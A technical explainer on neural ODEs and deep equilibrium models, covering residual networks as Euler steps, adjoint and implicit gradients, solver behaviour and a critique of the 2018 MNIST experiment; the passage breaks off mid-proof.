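# Neural ODEs and deep equilibrium models: two accounts of depth in neural networks

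## Layers, differential equations and fixed points

Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), introduced in 2018, and deep equilibrium models (DEQs), introduced in 2019, are neural networks without a fixed stack of layers. A neural ODE moves a vector of numbers along a continuous path and outputs the vector's position at a set time. A DEQ applies a single layer repeatedly until its output stops changing, then outputs the result. Each model also suggests an account of what depth does in ordinary layered networks. The mathematics behind both accounts is old, and examples with a single number show most of it.

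### Layers and the memory that training needs

A layer is a function with adjustable parameters, its weights. The simplest kind multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a second vector, and applies a simple function such as tanh to every entry. A network sends its input through the layers in order. The vector that one layer passes to the next is the hidden state, and the number of layers is the depth, written L below.

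Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the desired one. Backpropagation finds the direction of adjustment by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. At each layer it needs the layer's input, because the effect of a weight depends on the number it multiplies, as well as the sensitivity of the loss to the layer's output, which it has just computed. The computer must therefore keep every hidden state from the forward pass until the backward pass returns to it, so memory grows in proportion to depth. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) point out in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* that computing the gradients of a 152-layer image network takes about 22 GiB for a batch of 128 pictures, while the weights take 220 MiB. Both newer models avoid storing every state. The neural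 ODE recomputes its states backwards (the adjoint method), and the DEQ works from the resting point alone (implicit differentiation).

Depth can also make gradients vanish. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input state, and the backward pass multiplies one Jacobian per layer. If each one shrinks vectors by a factor of 0.8, fifty of them shrink the gradient to about a hundred-thousandth of its size, and the early layers barely learn. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, show the effect in a plain 12-layer network trained to separate red points from blue ones. Its final test accuracy was 51%, about chance.

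### A residual layer as one Euler step

The residual network (ResNet) eases that difficulty. Each layer adds a correction to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

h(k+1) = h(k) + f(h(k))

The Jacobian of this layer is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of f. When f is small, the product of the layers' Jacobians stays moderate, and people can train networks of around a thousand layers.

The same formula turns up in the numerical treatment of differential equations. An ordinary differential equation, dh/dt = f(h), gives the velocity of a moving point: a state at h moves in the direction f(h), at a speed equal to that vector's length. The function f is then a vector field, and following it for a set time carries every starting point to an end point, a map that mathematicians call the flow. Few such equations have solutions that anyone can write down, so in practice a numerical method,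 a solver, approximates them. Euler's method is the simplest. It holds the velocity constant for a short time Δt, moves the state by Δt · f(h), looks up the velocity at the new place, and repeats:

h(t + Δt) ≈ h(t) + Δt · f(h(t))

With Δt = 1 this is the residual update.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the step length. For dh/dt = −h with h = 1 at time 0, the exact value at time 1 is 1/e, about 0.368. A single step of length 1 uses the starting velocity, −1, throughout and gives 0. Two steps of length 0.5 give 0.5 and then 0.25. Ten steps of length 0.1 multiply the state by 0.9 ten times and give 0.349, and a hundred steps give 0.366. The error falls from about 0.019 with ten steps to about 0.002 with a hundred, so it is roughly proportional to one over the number of steps.

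Euler steps that are too long can make the state grow even when the exact solution shrinks. For example, the solution of dh/dt = −3h decays towards zero, but Euler steps of length 1 multiply the state by −2 and produce 1, −2, 4, −8. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2017) applies the standard stability condition to ResNets, which is that |1 + Δt·λ| should not exceed 1 for any eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian of f. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it does not turn. In the example, λ is −3 and Δt is 1, so |1 + Δt·λ| is 2, which violates the condition.

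Others were drawing the same connection that year. E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, described learning as choosing a vector field whose flow fits the data, with deep networks as discretised versions of such flows. E also remarked that numerical accuracy was not the main concern, because the differential equation is only a means of representing the data. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Finite Layer Neural Networks*, credited E with first observing the link and matched several other successful architectures to other solvers. They built a network on a two-step solver, so that each layer also draws on the state before last. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their 56-layer version had an error rate of 6.31%, against 6.37% for a 110-layer ResNet with twice as many parameters. This result supports the analogy as a source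 of designs, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary ResNet follows a differential equation, since a design can work for reasons unrelated to the idea that prompted it.

### When a deep residual network approaches an ODE

Any residual network can be written in the form of Euler's method by treating its corrections as velocities, but this alone doesn't show that an ODE describes the network. The hidden states also have to lie near a true solution of the ODE and get closer to it as depth grows. Two conditions together guarantee that the network's large-depth limit, meaning what its computation tends to as layers are added without bound, is an ODE.

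First, the corrections must shrink as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. If they had a fixed size and pointed the same way, the total change in the state would grow in proportion to L, without limit. Dividing each correction by L keeps the total bounded and makes each layer an Euler step of length 1/L towards time 1.

The second concerns the weights, which must change smoothly with depth. Layer 50 of 100 and layer 500 of 1,000 should have nearly the same weights because both are halfway through the network, and the difference between neighbouring layers should shrink as 1/L. Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, give a precise version of this for residual layers made of two weight matrices. If the weights of layer k are the values at k/L of fixed functions with a bounded rate of change, then the network's output differs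 from the ODE's by at most C/L, where C does not depend on the depth. The error in the worked example above shrank at the same rate.

A small case from Sander and colleagues shows what goes wrong without smoothness. Let every layer have one weight, alternately +1 and −1, and let its correction be the square of that weight divided by L. Every square is 1, so a network that starts from 0 ends at exactly 1, whatever its depth. An ODE needs a weight at every moment, including the moments between layers, and the obvious choice is to slide the weight evenly from +1 to −1 and back. The average square along the slide is one third, so the ODE ends at 1/3. The gap of 2/3 never closes. (Sliding the corrections instead of the weights would close it in this instance, but Sander and colleagues give another example in which that choice fails as well.)

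Ordinary training starts from independent random weights in every layer, so the weights do not vary smoothly with depth. The layers' independent corrections partly cancel, so the sum of L of them grows only as √L, and dividing by √L is enough to keep it finite. Under that scaling, according to *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022), the limit is a stochastic differential equation, in which random noise perturbs the state at every moment. Smooth weights with the 1/L factor give an ordinary differential equation instead.

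Independent weights with the 1/L factor also lead to an ODE, by a different route. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that the randomness of the weights averages out over many successive layers. At the start of training the average correction is close to zero, so a very deep network passes its input through almost unchanged. Gradient descent then shifts the weights of all the layers in a coordinated way, and the average corrections become a vector field. For a state of fixed size and a fixed number of training steps, the distance from the limit is at most of order 1/L + 1/√(LM), where M is the number of units in each layer. The theorem holds even for M = 1, because the averaging runs over the units of all the layers together. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, extended the result to states that grow with the network,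 provided that their size stays small compared with LM.

So smooth weights are sufficient but not necessary for an ODE limit. The limit requires that the corrections, summed over a short stretch of neighbouring layers, settle to a smooth average. The 1/L factor is harder to do without, although Marion and colleagues note that it is less common in practice than other scalings.

### One layer applied many times

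The easiest way to ensure smoothness is weight tying, which means using the same parameters in every layer. Tying also allows another way to make a network deep. In a tied residual network with the 1/L factor, adding layers shortens the steps but keeps the end time the same. Without the factor, each added layer is another step of the same length, so the state evolves for longer, which raises the question of where it ends up.

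Haber and Ruthotto plotted the paths of three points in a plane through ten identical layers, using three different choices of weights. The first choice moved the points apart, the second rotated them about the origin, and the third pulled them towards the origin. The third is stable but useless, because it erases the differences between the inputs, so the output depends less and less on the input.

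Input injection feeds the original input x into every application of the layer, so that repeated application does not erase it. Take the layer f(z) = 0.5z + x, where z is the hidden state. Without x, the layer would halve the state each time, and the state would shrink towards zero whatever the input. With x = 3 and a start at z = 0, repeated application gives 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, approaching 6. At 6 the layer returns 0.5 · 6 + 3 = 6. A state that a layer maps to itself is called a fixed point, or equilibrium. Solving z = 0.5z + x gives z = 2x, so the fixed point depends on the input but not on the starting state. From z = 100, the sequence runs 53, 29.5, 17.75 and also approaches 6.

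This is because each application halves the distance between any two states. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, or the smallest c for which |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ c·|a − b| for every a and b. For a smooth layer, it equals the largest factor by which the Jacobian at any state can stretch a vector. A function from a space to itself is a contraction if its Lipschitz constant is below 1. The contraction theorem guarantees that such a function has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. After k steps, the error is at most c^k times the distance from the starting point to the fixed point.

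In the proof, each step is at most c times as long as the one before, so the steps have a finite total length and the sequence converges. The limit is a fixed point because f is continuous. It is the only one, because f would leave the distance between two fixed points unchanged, but f shrinks every distance. In a layer of the form tanh(Wz + x), the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so f is a contraction whenever the matrix W shortens every nonzero vector.

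Repeating a layer is guaranteed to converge to a fixed point if the layer is a contraction, but a layer that isn't one may behave in several ways. The layer f(z) = −z + x has a fixed point at x/2, but repeating it from 0 alternates between x and 0. The layer f(z) = 2z + x has a fixed point at −x, and repetition diverges from it, although a solver can find it by solving z = 2z + x directly. The layer f(z) = z + 1 has no fixed point. When z is a vector, a layer can also stretch some distances at first and still converge, because near the fixed point all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

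Researchers were already training networks at their fixed points in the 1980s. *Backpropagation in Perceptrons with Feedback* (Almeida, 1989) extends backpropagation, until then limited to networks without loops, to networks whose units feed back into one another. In *Generalization of Backpropagation to Recurrent and Higher Order Neural Networks*, Pineda worked with units that obey the equation dx/dt = −x + g(Wx) + I, where I is the input and g is a curve like tanh. At rest this becomes x = g(Wx) + I, the fixed point of a tied layer with input injection, and an Euler step of length 1 applies that layer once. Pineda let the network settle, compared the resting state with the target, and adjusted W to move the resting state towards it. The gradient came from letting a second, linear system settle, so the method needed no record of the states the network passed through before it settled. Pineda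 knew that some weights make such a network oscillate, but assumed that it would settle, having found that it did in practice unless the weights were specially chosen.

### Stopping at a set time and stopping at rest

Pineda's kind of equation allows both readings of depth. With the layer f(z) = 0.5z + 3, it becomes dz/dt = −z + 0.5z + 3, starting here from z = 0. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) defines the output of a neural ODE as the state at a set time T. At T = 1 that is about 2.36. The output depends on the path, so a later T or another starting point would give a different number. The output of a DEQ is 6, the state at which dz/dt = 0. The starting point, step length and choice of solver affect only the amount of computation needed to reach it, as long as there is a single fixed point and the solver finds it.

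Each account may hold only for networks built to fit it. A neural ODE follows a differential equation because it computes its output with an ODE solver, and a DEQ reaches a fixed point because its output is defined as one. An ordinary deep network, whose layers have separate weights, has neither guarantee. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) measured the weights of trained ResNets of increasing depth. Depending on the architecture, they found a different kind of ODE limit, a stochastic differential equation, or neither.

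## The 2018 ODE network on handwritten digits

Chen and colleagues tested their neural ODE as an image classifier on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits, including 10,000 for testing. The task is easy. In 1998, a network with a single hidden layer classified 98.4% of the test pictures correctly. The experiment could therefore show whether an ODE solver can replace a stack of layers without losing accuracy, but it was unlikely to show which design is better.

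### Six residual blocks become one solve

The starting point was a small ResNet. It reduces the picture twice to a coarser grid (downsampling) and then applies six residual blocks. A block is a short stack of layers that together compute one correction to the hidden state, and each block has its own weights:

z(k+1) = z(k) + f(z(k), θ(k)), for k = 0 to 5

The ODE-Net, as Chen and colleagues call their version, keeps the downsampling layers and replaces all six blocks with one differential equation:

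dz/dt = f(z(t), t, θ)

The downsampled image is the state at a start time t0, and the network computes its answer from the state at an end time t1. Chen and colleagues write the operation as ODESolve(z(t0), f, t0, t1, θ), a function that takes the starting state, a vector field f, the two times and the weights θ, and returns the final state. This function acts as one more layer in the network.

Unlike a ResNet's weights, θ has no layer index. A continuous path has infinitely many moments between t0 and t1, so storing separate weights for each would take infinitely many weights, as Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2020) point out in *TorchDyn*. The usual solution is to use one set of weights throughout and give f the time t as an extra input. If t enters the first layer of f alongside the state, that layer's effective bias changes linearly with t, while every other weight stays the same. In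 an example from Poli and colleagues, f has 386 weights and the solver calls it 40 times, whereas 40 separate layers of that size would have 15,440 weights.

This makes the ODE-Net closely related to a weight-tied ResNet. The large-depth limit of a ResNet with smoothly varying weights is more flexible because all of its weights can change with depth.

An ODE also needs a unique solution for its end state to serve as an output. Picard's theorem guarantees one if f is Lipschitz in the state and continuous in time, as it is for networks with finite weights and the usual tanh or ReLU functions. Because the solution is unique, two paths can never merge, and Dupont (2019) proved in *Augmented Neural ODEs* that there are functions no neural ODE can represent.

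### How the solver chooses its steps

In Euler's method, the user chooses the step length. An adaptive solver sets it by estimating the error at each step, commonly by computing the step with two methods of different accuracy and comparing the results.

The earlier example, dz/dt = −z, starts from z = 1 and should reach 0.368 at time 1. An Euler step of length Δt multiplies the state by 1 − Δt. Heun's method averages the velocities at the start of the step and at the point where the Euler step lands, which multiplies the state by 1 − Δt + Δt²/2. The two answers differ by z·Δt²/2, and the solver uses this difference as its error estimate.

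Suppose the user tolerates an error of 0.01 per step. A first attempt with Δt = 1 gives 0 by one method and 0.5 by the other. The difference is fifty times the tolerance, so the solver rejects the step. Because the difference shrinks with the square of Δt, the solver calculates that a step of about 0.14 will pass, and it does. As the state gets smaller, the same tolerance allows longer steps, up to about 0.21 by time 0.8. The solver reaches time 1 in six accepted steps, with a value of 0.370. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it takes about 56 steps.

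Practical solvers use an error estimate to decide whether to accept each step, as Kidger, Chen and Lyons (2021) describe in *Hey, that's not an ODE*. The user sets an absolute tolerance and a relative one. For each entry of the state, the solver multiplies the relative tolerance by the size of the entry, adds the absolute tolerance, and divides the error estimate by the result. It then combines these scaled errors into one number r, accepts the step if r is at most 1, and otherwise retries with a shorter step. A common default, the Dormand–Prince method, evaluates f six times per step.

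For MNIST, Chen and colleagues used an older family of solvers, the implicit Adams methods. An implicit method defines the new state by an equation with that state on both sides, which the solver must solve at every step. Implicit methods have better error guarantees than explicit ones such as Euler's, but backpropagating through them is awkward, so a way to compute the gradient without doing so was attractive.

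### The adjoint method

Let L be the loss, computed from the final state z(t1). The adjoint is the sensitivity of the loss to the hidden state at time t:

a(t) = dL/dz(t)

The adjoint, a(t), has one entry for each entry of the state and is the continuous counterpart of the gradient that backpropagation passes from layer to layer. Ordinary backpropagation through the layers after the ODE gives the adjoint's value at the end time, a(t1).

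Earlier values come from the chain rule. Over a short time ε the state moves by roughly one Euler step, z(t+ε) ≈ z(t) + ε·f(z(t), t, θ). The Jacobian of this step is I + ε·∂f/∂z, where I is the identity matrix, exactly as for a residual layer. The sensitivity at time t is therefore the sensitivity at time t+ε multiplied by that Jacobian:

a(t) ≈ a(t+ε) · (I + ε·∂f/∂z)

Subtracting a(t) from a(t+ε) and dividing by ε gives −a(t+ε)·∂f/∂z, with an error that vanishes as ε goes to zero. In the limit the adjoint obeys a differential equation of its own:

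da/dt = −a(t) · ∂f/∂z

The solver starts from a(t1) and follows this equation backwards to t0.

The gradient for the weights takes one more step. The same θ acts at every moment, so its total effect on the loss is the sum of its effects over all the short stretches of time. During one stretch of length ε, a small change in θ shifts the state by ε·∂f/∂θ times that change, and the adjoint converts the shift into a change in the loss. Adding up the stretches gives an integral:

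dL/dθ = ∫ a(t) · ∂f/∂θ dt, from t0 to t1

The same solver also integrates a running total g backward from t1 to t0. This total is zero at t1 and obeys dg/dt = −a(t)·∂f/∂θ, so its value at t0 is the gradient dL/dθ.

The equation dz/dt = θz is a simple test of the adjoint method. Let θ = −1 and z(0) = 1, and let the loss be z(1), which is e^θ, or about 0.368. Here ∂f/∂z is θ, so the adjoint equation is da/dt = a with a(1) = 1, which gives a(t) = e^(t−1). The derivative ∂f/∂θ is z(t), which is e^(−t). The gradient with respect to θ is the integral from 0 to 1 of the product of these two, which is e^(−1) at every t, so the gradient is about 0.368. Differentiating e^θ directly gives the same number.

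Both backward equations need the state z(t) at every moment, because the derivatives of f depend on it. The adjoint method recomputes z(t) by solving the original equation in reverse from z(t1), whereas ordinary backpropagation would read it from memory. The solver handles z, a and g together as one vector in a single backward solve.

The solver saves memory by storing only the current long vector, which has two numbers per entry of the hidden state and one per weight, and the workings of a single evaluation of f. A solve with a thousand steps therefore needs no more memory than one with ten. The solver also doesn't need the full Jacobian, which would have D² entries for a state of D numbers, because automatic differentiation computes the product a·∂f/∂z directly, with about as much computation as evaluating f.

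The method comes from 1960s control theory, and others proposed it for continuous-time networks in 1988 and 1995. Chen and colleagues turned it into a general component that works with any solver and fits inside a larger network.

The adjoint method's weakness is that the state it recomputes in the backward solve only approximates the state from the forward solve. If the forward dynamics pull paths together, the reversed dynamics push them apart, so errors grow. With dz/dt = −3z, an error grows about twentyfold over one unit of time backwards and about 160,000-fold over four. Chen and colleagues suggested saving a few states along the way and restarting the reconstruction from each. They did not find the problem serious in their own experiments, but reconstruction has since failed on a large ImageNet model.

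### The MNIST results and the parameter count

Chen and colleagues also trained the RK-Net, which has the ODE-Net's architecture, by backpropagating directly through an explicit Runge–Kutta solver (Heun's method is a simple example). They took the figure for the one-hidden-layer network from work published in 1998.

| Network | Test error | Weights | Memory for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer (1998) | 1.60% | 0.24 million | not reported |
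| ResNet | 0.41% | 0.60 million | grows with the number of layers |
| RK-Net | 0.47% | 0.22 million | grows with the number of function evaluations |
| ODE-Net | 0.42% | 0.22 million | constant |

On a test set of 10,000 pictures, these error rates mean that the ResNet got 41 wrong, the ODE-Net 42 and the RK-Net 47. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size, so the three are indistinguishable in accuracy. The ODE-Net's result shows that a solver with a learned vector field can replace six residual blocks on this task, and that the adjoint method produces gradients good enough to train the network.

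Backpropagating through a solver gives the exact gradient of the solver's output, while the adjoint method approximates the gradient of the ODE's true solution. Xu, Chen and Li (2023), in *Correcting Auto-Differentiation in Neural-ODE Training*, showed that the two can disagree badly when the weights vary with time. Their clearest case is the midpoint method, which takes a half step, evaluates the velocity there and uses it for the full step. The weights at the start of the step affect only where the half step lands, so backpropagation gives them a gradient near zero, and training updates mostly the half-step weights. This problem doesn't explain the RK-Net's slightly worse figure, because the RK-Net uses a single θ for all times. The contributions from all the evaluations add up to an approximation of the integral in the adjoint method.

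The ODE-Net has little more than a third as many weights as the ResNet, but weight sharing explains this saving as well as continuous depth does. If f is about the size of one residual block, replacing six blocks with one f removes the weights of five blocks, so the saving of 0.38 million is about 76,000 weights per block. About 0.14 million of the ODE-Net's 0.22 million weights would then be outside the ODE, mostly in ordinary downsampling layers.

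The experiment lacks two comparisons that would separate the explanations. One is a ResNet that applies a single tied block six times, which would have as many weights as the ODE network but no differential equation. The other is an ordinary ResNet with fewer blocks, since nothing in the results indicates that MNIST needs six. The one-hidden-layer network has a similar number of weights, but it is a poor substitute because it lacks the convolutional layers that let modern image networks use few weights.

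Later statements by the team support this doubt. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's four authors, gave a talk called *Reflecting on Neural ODEs* (2019) at a workshop for researchers reassessing their own work. According to AIM's report on the talk, *Noted ML Researcher Exposes His Own Paper At NeurIPS, Sets Healthy Precedent* (2019), he acknowledged that the team had not tuned its baselines, that some claims about the results lacked support, and that he had at first brushed off questions as a technicality. In the 2026 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues thank Yuval Frommer "for pointing out an unsupported claim about parameter efficiency", but the introduction still lists parameter efficiency among the benefits of the approach and cites the MNIST experiment for it.

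The experiment also does not show whether the ResNet's six blocks were following a differential equation, since two separately trained networks can classify the same digits equally well using quite different computations.

### Function evaluations as a kind of depth

Because an ODE-Net has no layers to count, Chen and colleagues proposed using the number of times the solver calls f as an implicit number of layers. The time a forward pass takes is proportional to this number. The solver sets it, so it depends on the input as well as the weights.

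"Neural Ordinary Differential Equations" reports that the number of times the solver evaluated the network rose throughout training, and suggests that the network's dynamics were becoming more complex. A solver needs many steps when the state's path turns sharply or its speed changes suddenly, but few when the velocity changes little, however far the state travels. On this reading, training bends the paths, so the solver needs more steps to follow them.

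Loosening the tolerance reduces the number of evaluations. For MNIST, Chen and colleagues could set it to 0.001 without harming accuracy, although their default for sequence models was 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. They suggested training with a tight tolerance and then loosening it to make the finished network faster. This relies on the network having learned a vector field that any adequate solver can follow, but some trained networks depend on the solver used in training.

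The evaluation count therefore depends on the user's settings as well as the network. Kidger and colleagues trained a neural ODE driven by one-second recordings of ten spoken words at three tolerances, each ten times tighter than the one before. The total number of evaluations in the backward pass over training rose from 14 million to 31 million and then to 78 million, while test accuracy stayed between 92.4% and 92.8%. Extra solver steps trace the same path more finely, unlike extra layers in an ordinary network, which add weights and can change what the network is able to compute.

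The part of the evaluation count that depends on the input also depends on the other pictures in the batch. Chen and colleagues processed each batch by joining the pictures' states into one large ODE. They warned that this could multiply the number of evaluations, though in practice they saw no substantial increase. *Accelerating massive ensembles of ordinary differential equations* (2026) reports that torchdiffeq, the solver library that Chen and colleagues released, advances all the trajectories in a batch with one step size, which the most demanding trajectory determines. An easy digit therefore gets the same "depth" as a hard one in its batch.

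### The correction of 2026

In 2018 Chen and colleagues reported that the backward solve needed about half as many evaluations as the forward solve. They called this surprising and took it to suggest that the adjoint method saved computation as well as memory, because ordinary backpropagation has to go back through every forward evaluation.

Eight years later Leonardo Vanni and five colleagues, who were replicating a later paper on neural ODEs, traced the reported ratio of backward to forward evaluations to a logging error in the code. Chen and colleagues corrected the ratio in a footnote, which puts its median at about 0.8.

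The change matters because the two methods do different work in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results, so it needs only one backward sweep through f for each forward evaluation. The adjoint method doesn't store them, so each of its backward evaluations runs f forwards again before sweeping back. If the two directions take about the same time, the backward passes would take equally long at a ratio of 0.5 backward evaluations per forward evaluation. At a ratio of 0.8, the adjoint method's backward pass takes about 60% longer, though its memory use stays constant.

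The ratio also depends on which errors the solver checks. Kidger and colleagues noticed that standard solvers check the error in the running total g as strictly as the errors in z and a. Unlike those errors, an error in g doesn't affect anything the solver computes afterwards, so the strict check makes the solver reject steps that were good enough. Leaving g out of the check cut the number of backward evaluations by a median of 40% across their experiments, and by 62% at the tightest tolerance on the spoken words, with no loss of accuracy.

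### Where neural ODEs are used now

Chen and colleagues also applied the same method to two other problems in 2018, and these uses have lasted better than the image classifier. The first was predicting how noisy spirals continue from irregularly timed observations. With 30 observations per spiral, the neural ODE had a prediction error of 0.164, against 0.394 for a recurrent network, a standard model that reads a sequence one item at a time. With 100 observations the gap narrowed to 0.135 against 0.181, so the ODE helped most where data were sparse. The second was a generative model, the continuous normalizing flow, which turns random noise into data by moving it along a vector field. Training such a model requires tracking how the flow changes the probability density. For a discrete layer, this generally means computing the determinant of the layer's Jacobian, which takes time that grows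 with the cube of the state's size. In continuous time, the logarithm of the density changes at a rate of minus the trace of ∂f/∂z, which is simply the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries.

Researchers now mostly use neural ODEs where t has a meaning of its own, so their success in these applications is no evidence about depth in layered networks. Kidger and colleagues listed the main applications as time series, generative flows and the modelling or control of physical systems. In time series and physical systems, t is clock time. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-Based Graph Structure Inference*, fitted a neural ODE to simulated springs, oscillators, neurons and genes to work out which units influence which, and matched or beat seven other methods in 30 of 32 comparisons. *ICODEN* (2026) applies a neural ODE to interval-censored data,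 where observers know only that an event happened between two examinations. *Comparing Physics-Informed and Neural ODE Approaches for Modeling Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2026) tests neural ODEs on the Morris–Lecar equations, which describe the voltage of a nerve cell, and *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) applies them to social data. In a generative flow, t is a noise level that runs from pure noise to finished data. The vector field may itself be a deep network with many ordinary layers, and the solver runs through all of them at each value of t.

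## The 2019 equilibrium model for language

The ODE-Net replaced a stack of layers with one vector field but kept a fixed end time. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, dropped the end time. Their model outputs the state that a single layer would reach if it were applied repeatedly forever. They tested it on predicting the next word of a text, a harder task than recognizing handwritten digits.

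### Tied layers that settle as they repeat

By 2019 several networks with the same weights in every layer had matched ordinary networks on language tasks. Bai and colleagues studied two of them, the universal transformer and TrellisNet. The universal transformer is a weight-tied version of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. A transformer layer starts with attention, which adds information from other words' vectors to each word's vector, and then runs a small network on each vector separately. TrellisNet combines nearby words by convolution instead of attention.

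In both networks the hidden state is a sequence of vectors, one per word, and each layer updates all the vectors at once. A word's vector can depend only on that word and earlier ones, because the model must predict the next word without access to it.

Bai and colleagues took trained networks of both kinds and kept applying the layer to test sequences of 100 to 800 words, well past the usual depth. The changes to the state shrank as the layer repeated. The TrellisNet settled, while the transformer tended to swing around a fixed point without quite reaching it. They described the pattern as one of diminishing returns, in which each added layer contributes less until the state stops moving. A model could then skip the layers and solve directly for the state they approach:

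z* = f(z*; x)

Here f is the tied layer, x is the input, which the model injects at every application of f, and z* is the fixed point for the whole sequence. A final layer converts z* into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

### Finding the fixed point with Broyden's method

Applying f repeatedly is the simplest way to look for z*, but it can be slow, and it fails if the state oscillates. Bai and colleagues instead defined g(z) = f(z; x) − z and looked for a state where g(z) = 0.

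Newton's method does this by approximating g with a linear function near the current state and jumping to the point where that function is zero. Each jump needs the inverse of the Jacobian of g. If a sequence has 150 words and each word is represented by 500 numbers, the state has 75,000 entries and the Jacobian has 5.6 billion. The time to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size.

Broyden's method, published in 1965, avoids the Jacobian. It keeps an estimate B of the inverse and takes steps of the form

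z(new) = z − α · B · g(z)

where α is a step size. After each step the solver knows how far the state moved and how much g changed, and it corrects B so that B maps that change in g to that change in z. The correction is one column vector multiplied by one row vector, so the solver can store a pair of vectors per step instead of a huge matrix. Bai and colleagues started B at minus the identity matrix. With α = 1, the first step then goes to z + g(z), which is f(z), so it is a plain application of the layer.

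With f(z) = 0.5z + 3, the function g is 3 − 0.5z and the fixed point is 6. At z = 0, g is 3, so the first step goes to z = 3, where g is 1.5. Since z rose by 3 and g fell by 1.5, B becomes 3/(−1.5) = −2. The second step goes to 3 + 2 · 1.5 = 6, the fixed point. Applying f repeatedly from 0 reaches only 4.5 after two steps and takes ten to come within 0.01 of 6. The method also solves f(z) = −z + 3, for which repeated application alternates between 0 and 3 forever. Its first step goes from 0 to 3, and its second goes to the fixed point, 1.5.

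These examples take two steps because g is a straight line in one dimension. A real layer is curved and its state has many thousands of dimensions, so the solver needs more steps. It stops when g is small enough or when it reaches a set limit. Bai and colleagues used a tolerance a thousand times looser for testing than for training. On sequences of 75 words, they found that 30 iterations were generally enough for competitive accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly once the tolerance became too loose.

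### A gradient that needs only the fixed point

Training a DEQ requires the derivative of z* with respect to the weights θ. Backpropagating through the solver can compute it but requires storing every step. Implicit differentiation avoids this storage by differentiating the equation that z* satisfies.

A small change in θ affects f(z*; x) in two ways. The layer gives a different output for the same state, at a rate of ∂f/∂θ, and the state itself moves, which the layer's Jacobian J, evaluated at z*, converts into a further change in the output. At a fixed point the output equals the state, so

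dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + J · dz*/dθ

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − J) · dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ, and therefore

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ

The gradient of the loss ℓ follows from the chain rule:

dℓ/dθ = ∂ℓ/∂z* · (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ

Every quantity on the right is evaluated at the fixed point, so the expression does not depend on the choice of solver or its intermediate states.

The layer f(z) = 0.5z + x provides a check, with x in place of θ. Its Jacobian is 0.5 and ∂f/∂x is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. This is correct because the fixed point is 2x. The formula also works for the weight. If the layer is written as wz + x, then ∂f/∂w is the state z, which is 6 at the fixed point when w = 0.5 and x = 3. Multiplying by 2 gives 12. Differentiating the fixed point x/(1 − w) directly gives x/(1 − w)² = 3/0.25, which is also 12.

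The inverse has a link to ordinary backpropagation. If all the eigenvalues of J are smaller than 1 in absolute value, then

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

In the example, this is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. Backpropagating through the last k applications of a layer that has already settled gives the first k terms of the sum. As Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, the implicit gradient is therefore the limit of ordinary backpropagation as the number of layers grows, provided that the layers converge. (Keeping only the first term gives the one-step gradient, which some puzzle-solving networks use.)

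The formula requires only that I − J be invertible. For the layer f(z) = 2z + x, the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + … diverges, but the formula gives 1/(1 − 2) = −1, which is the correct derivative with respect to x because the fixed point is −x. The condition fails for f(z) = z + 1, where 1 − J is zero and there is no fixed point to differentiate. *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) states the general result, the implicit function theorem, for DEQs. When I − J is invertible, the fixed point moves smoothly under small enough changes to the weights.

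In practice no one inverts I − J. The computer looks for a row vector y that satisfies

y = y · J + ∂ℓ/∂z*

and then multiplies it by ∂f/∂θ. Each product y · J takes one backward sweep through a single layer. This is a second fixed-point equation, and because it is linear, it is easier to solve than the one for z*. Pineda let this second system settle by itself, whereas Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method again.

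A DEQ therefore has to keep only z*, the input and the intermediate values from one application of f for its backward pass. Unlike a neural ODE trained with the adjoint method, it has no path to rebuild. Its gradient still contains error, because the formula is exact only at the true fixed point, while the solver stops near that point and also solves the equation for y approximately. McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, attribute much of the instability in DEQ training to these approximations, and they designed a variant with exact gradients that needs far fewer function evaluations.

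### What a single tied layer can represent

Bai and colleagues proved that any stack of the simplest kind of layer has an exact weight-tied equivalent, a network of the same depth that repeats a single layer. Using one layer throughout is therefore less restrictive than it looks.

The proof constructs the equivalent. Take a network with three different layers, so that h1 = f1(x), h2 = f2(h1) and h3 = f3(h2). The tied version has a state with three compartments, p, q and r, and one layer that performs all three operations every time:

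F(p, q, r; x) = (f1(x), f2(p), f3(q))

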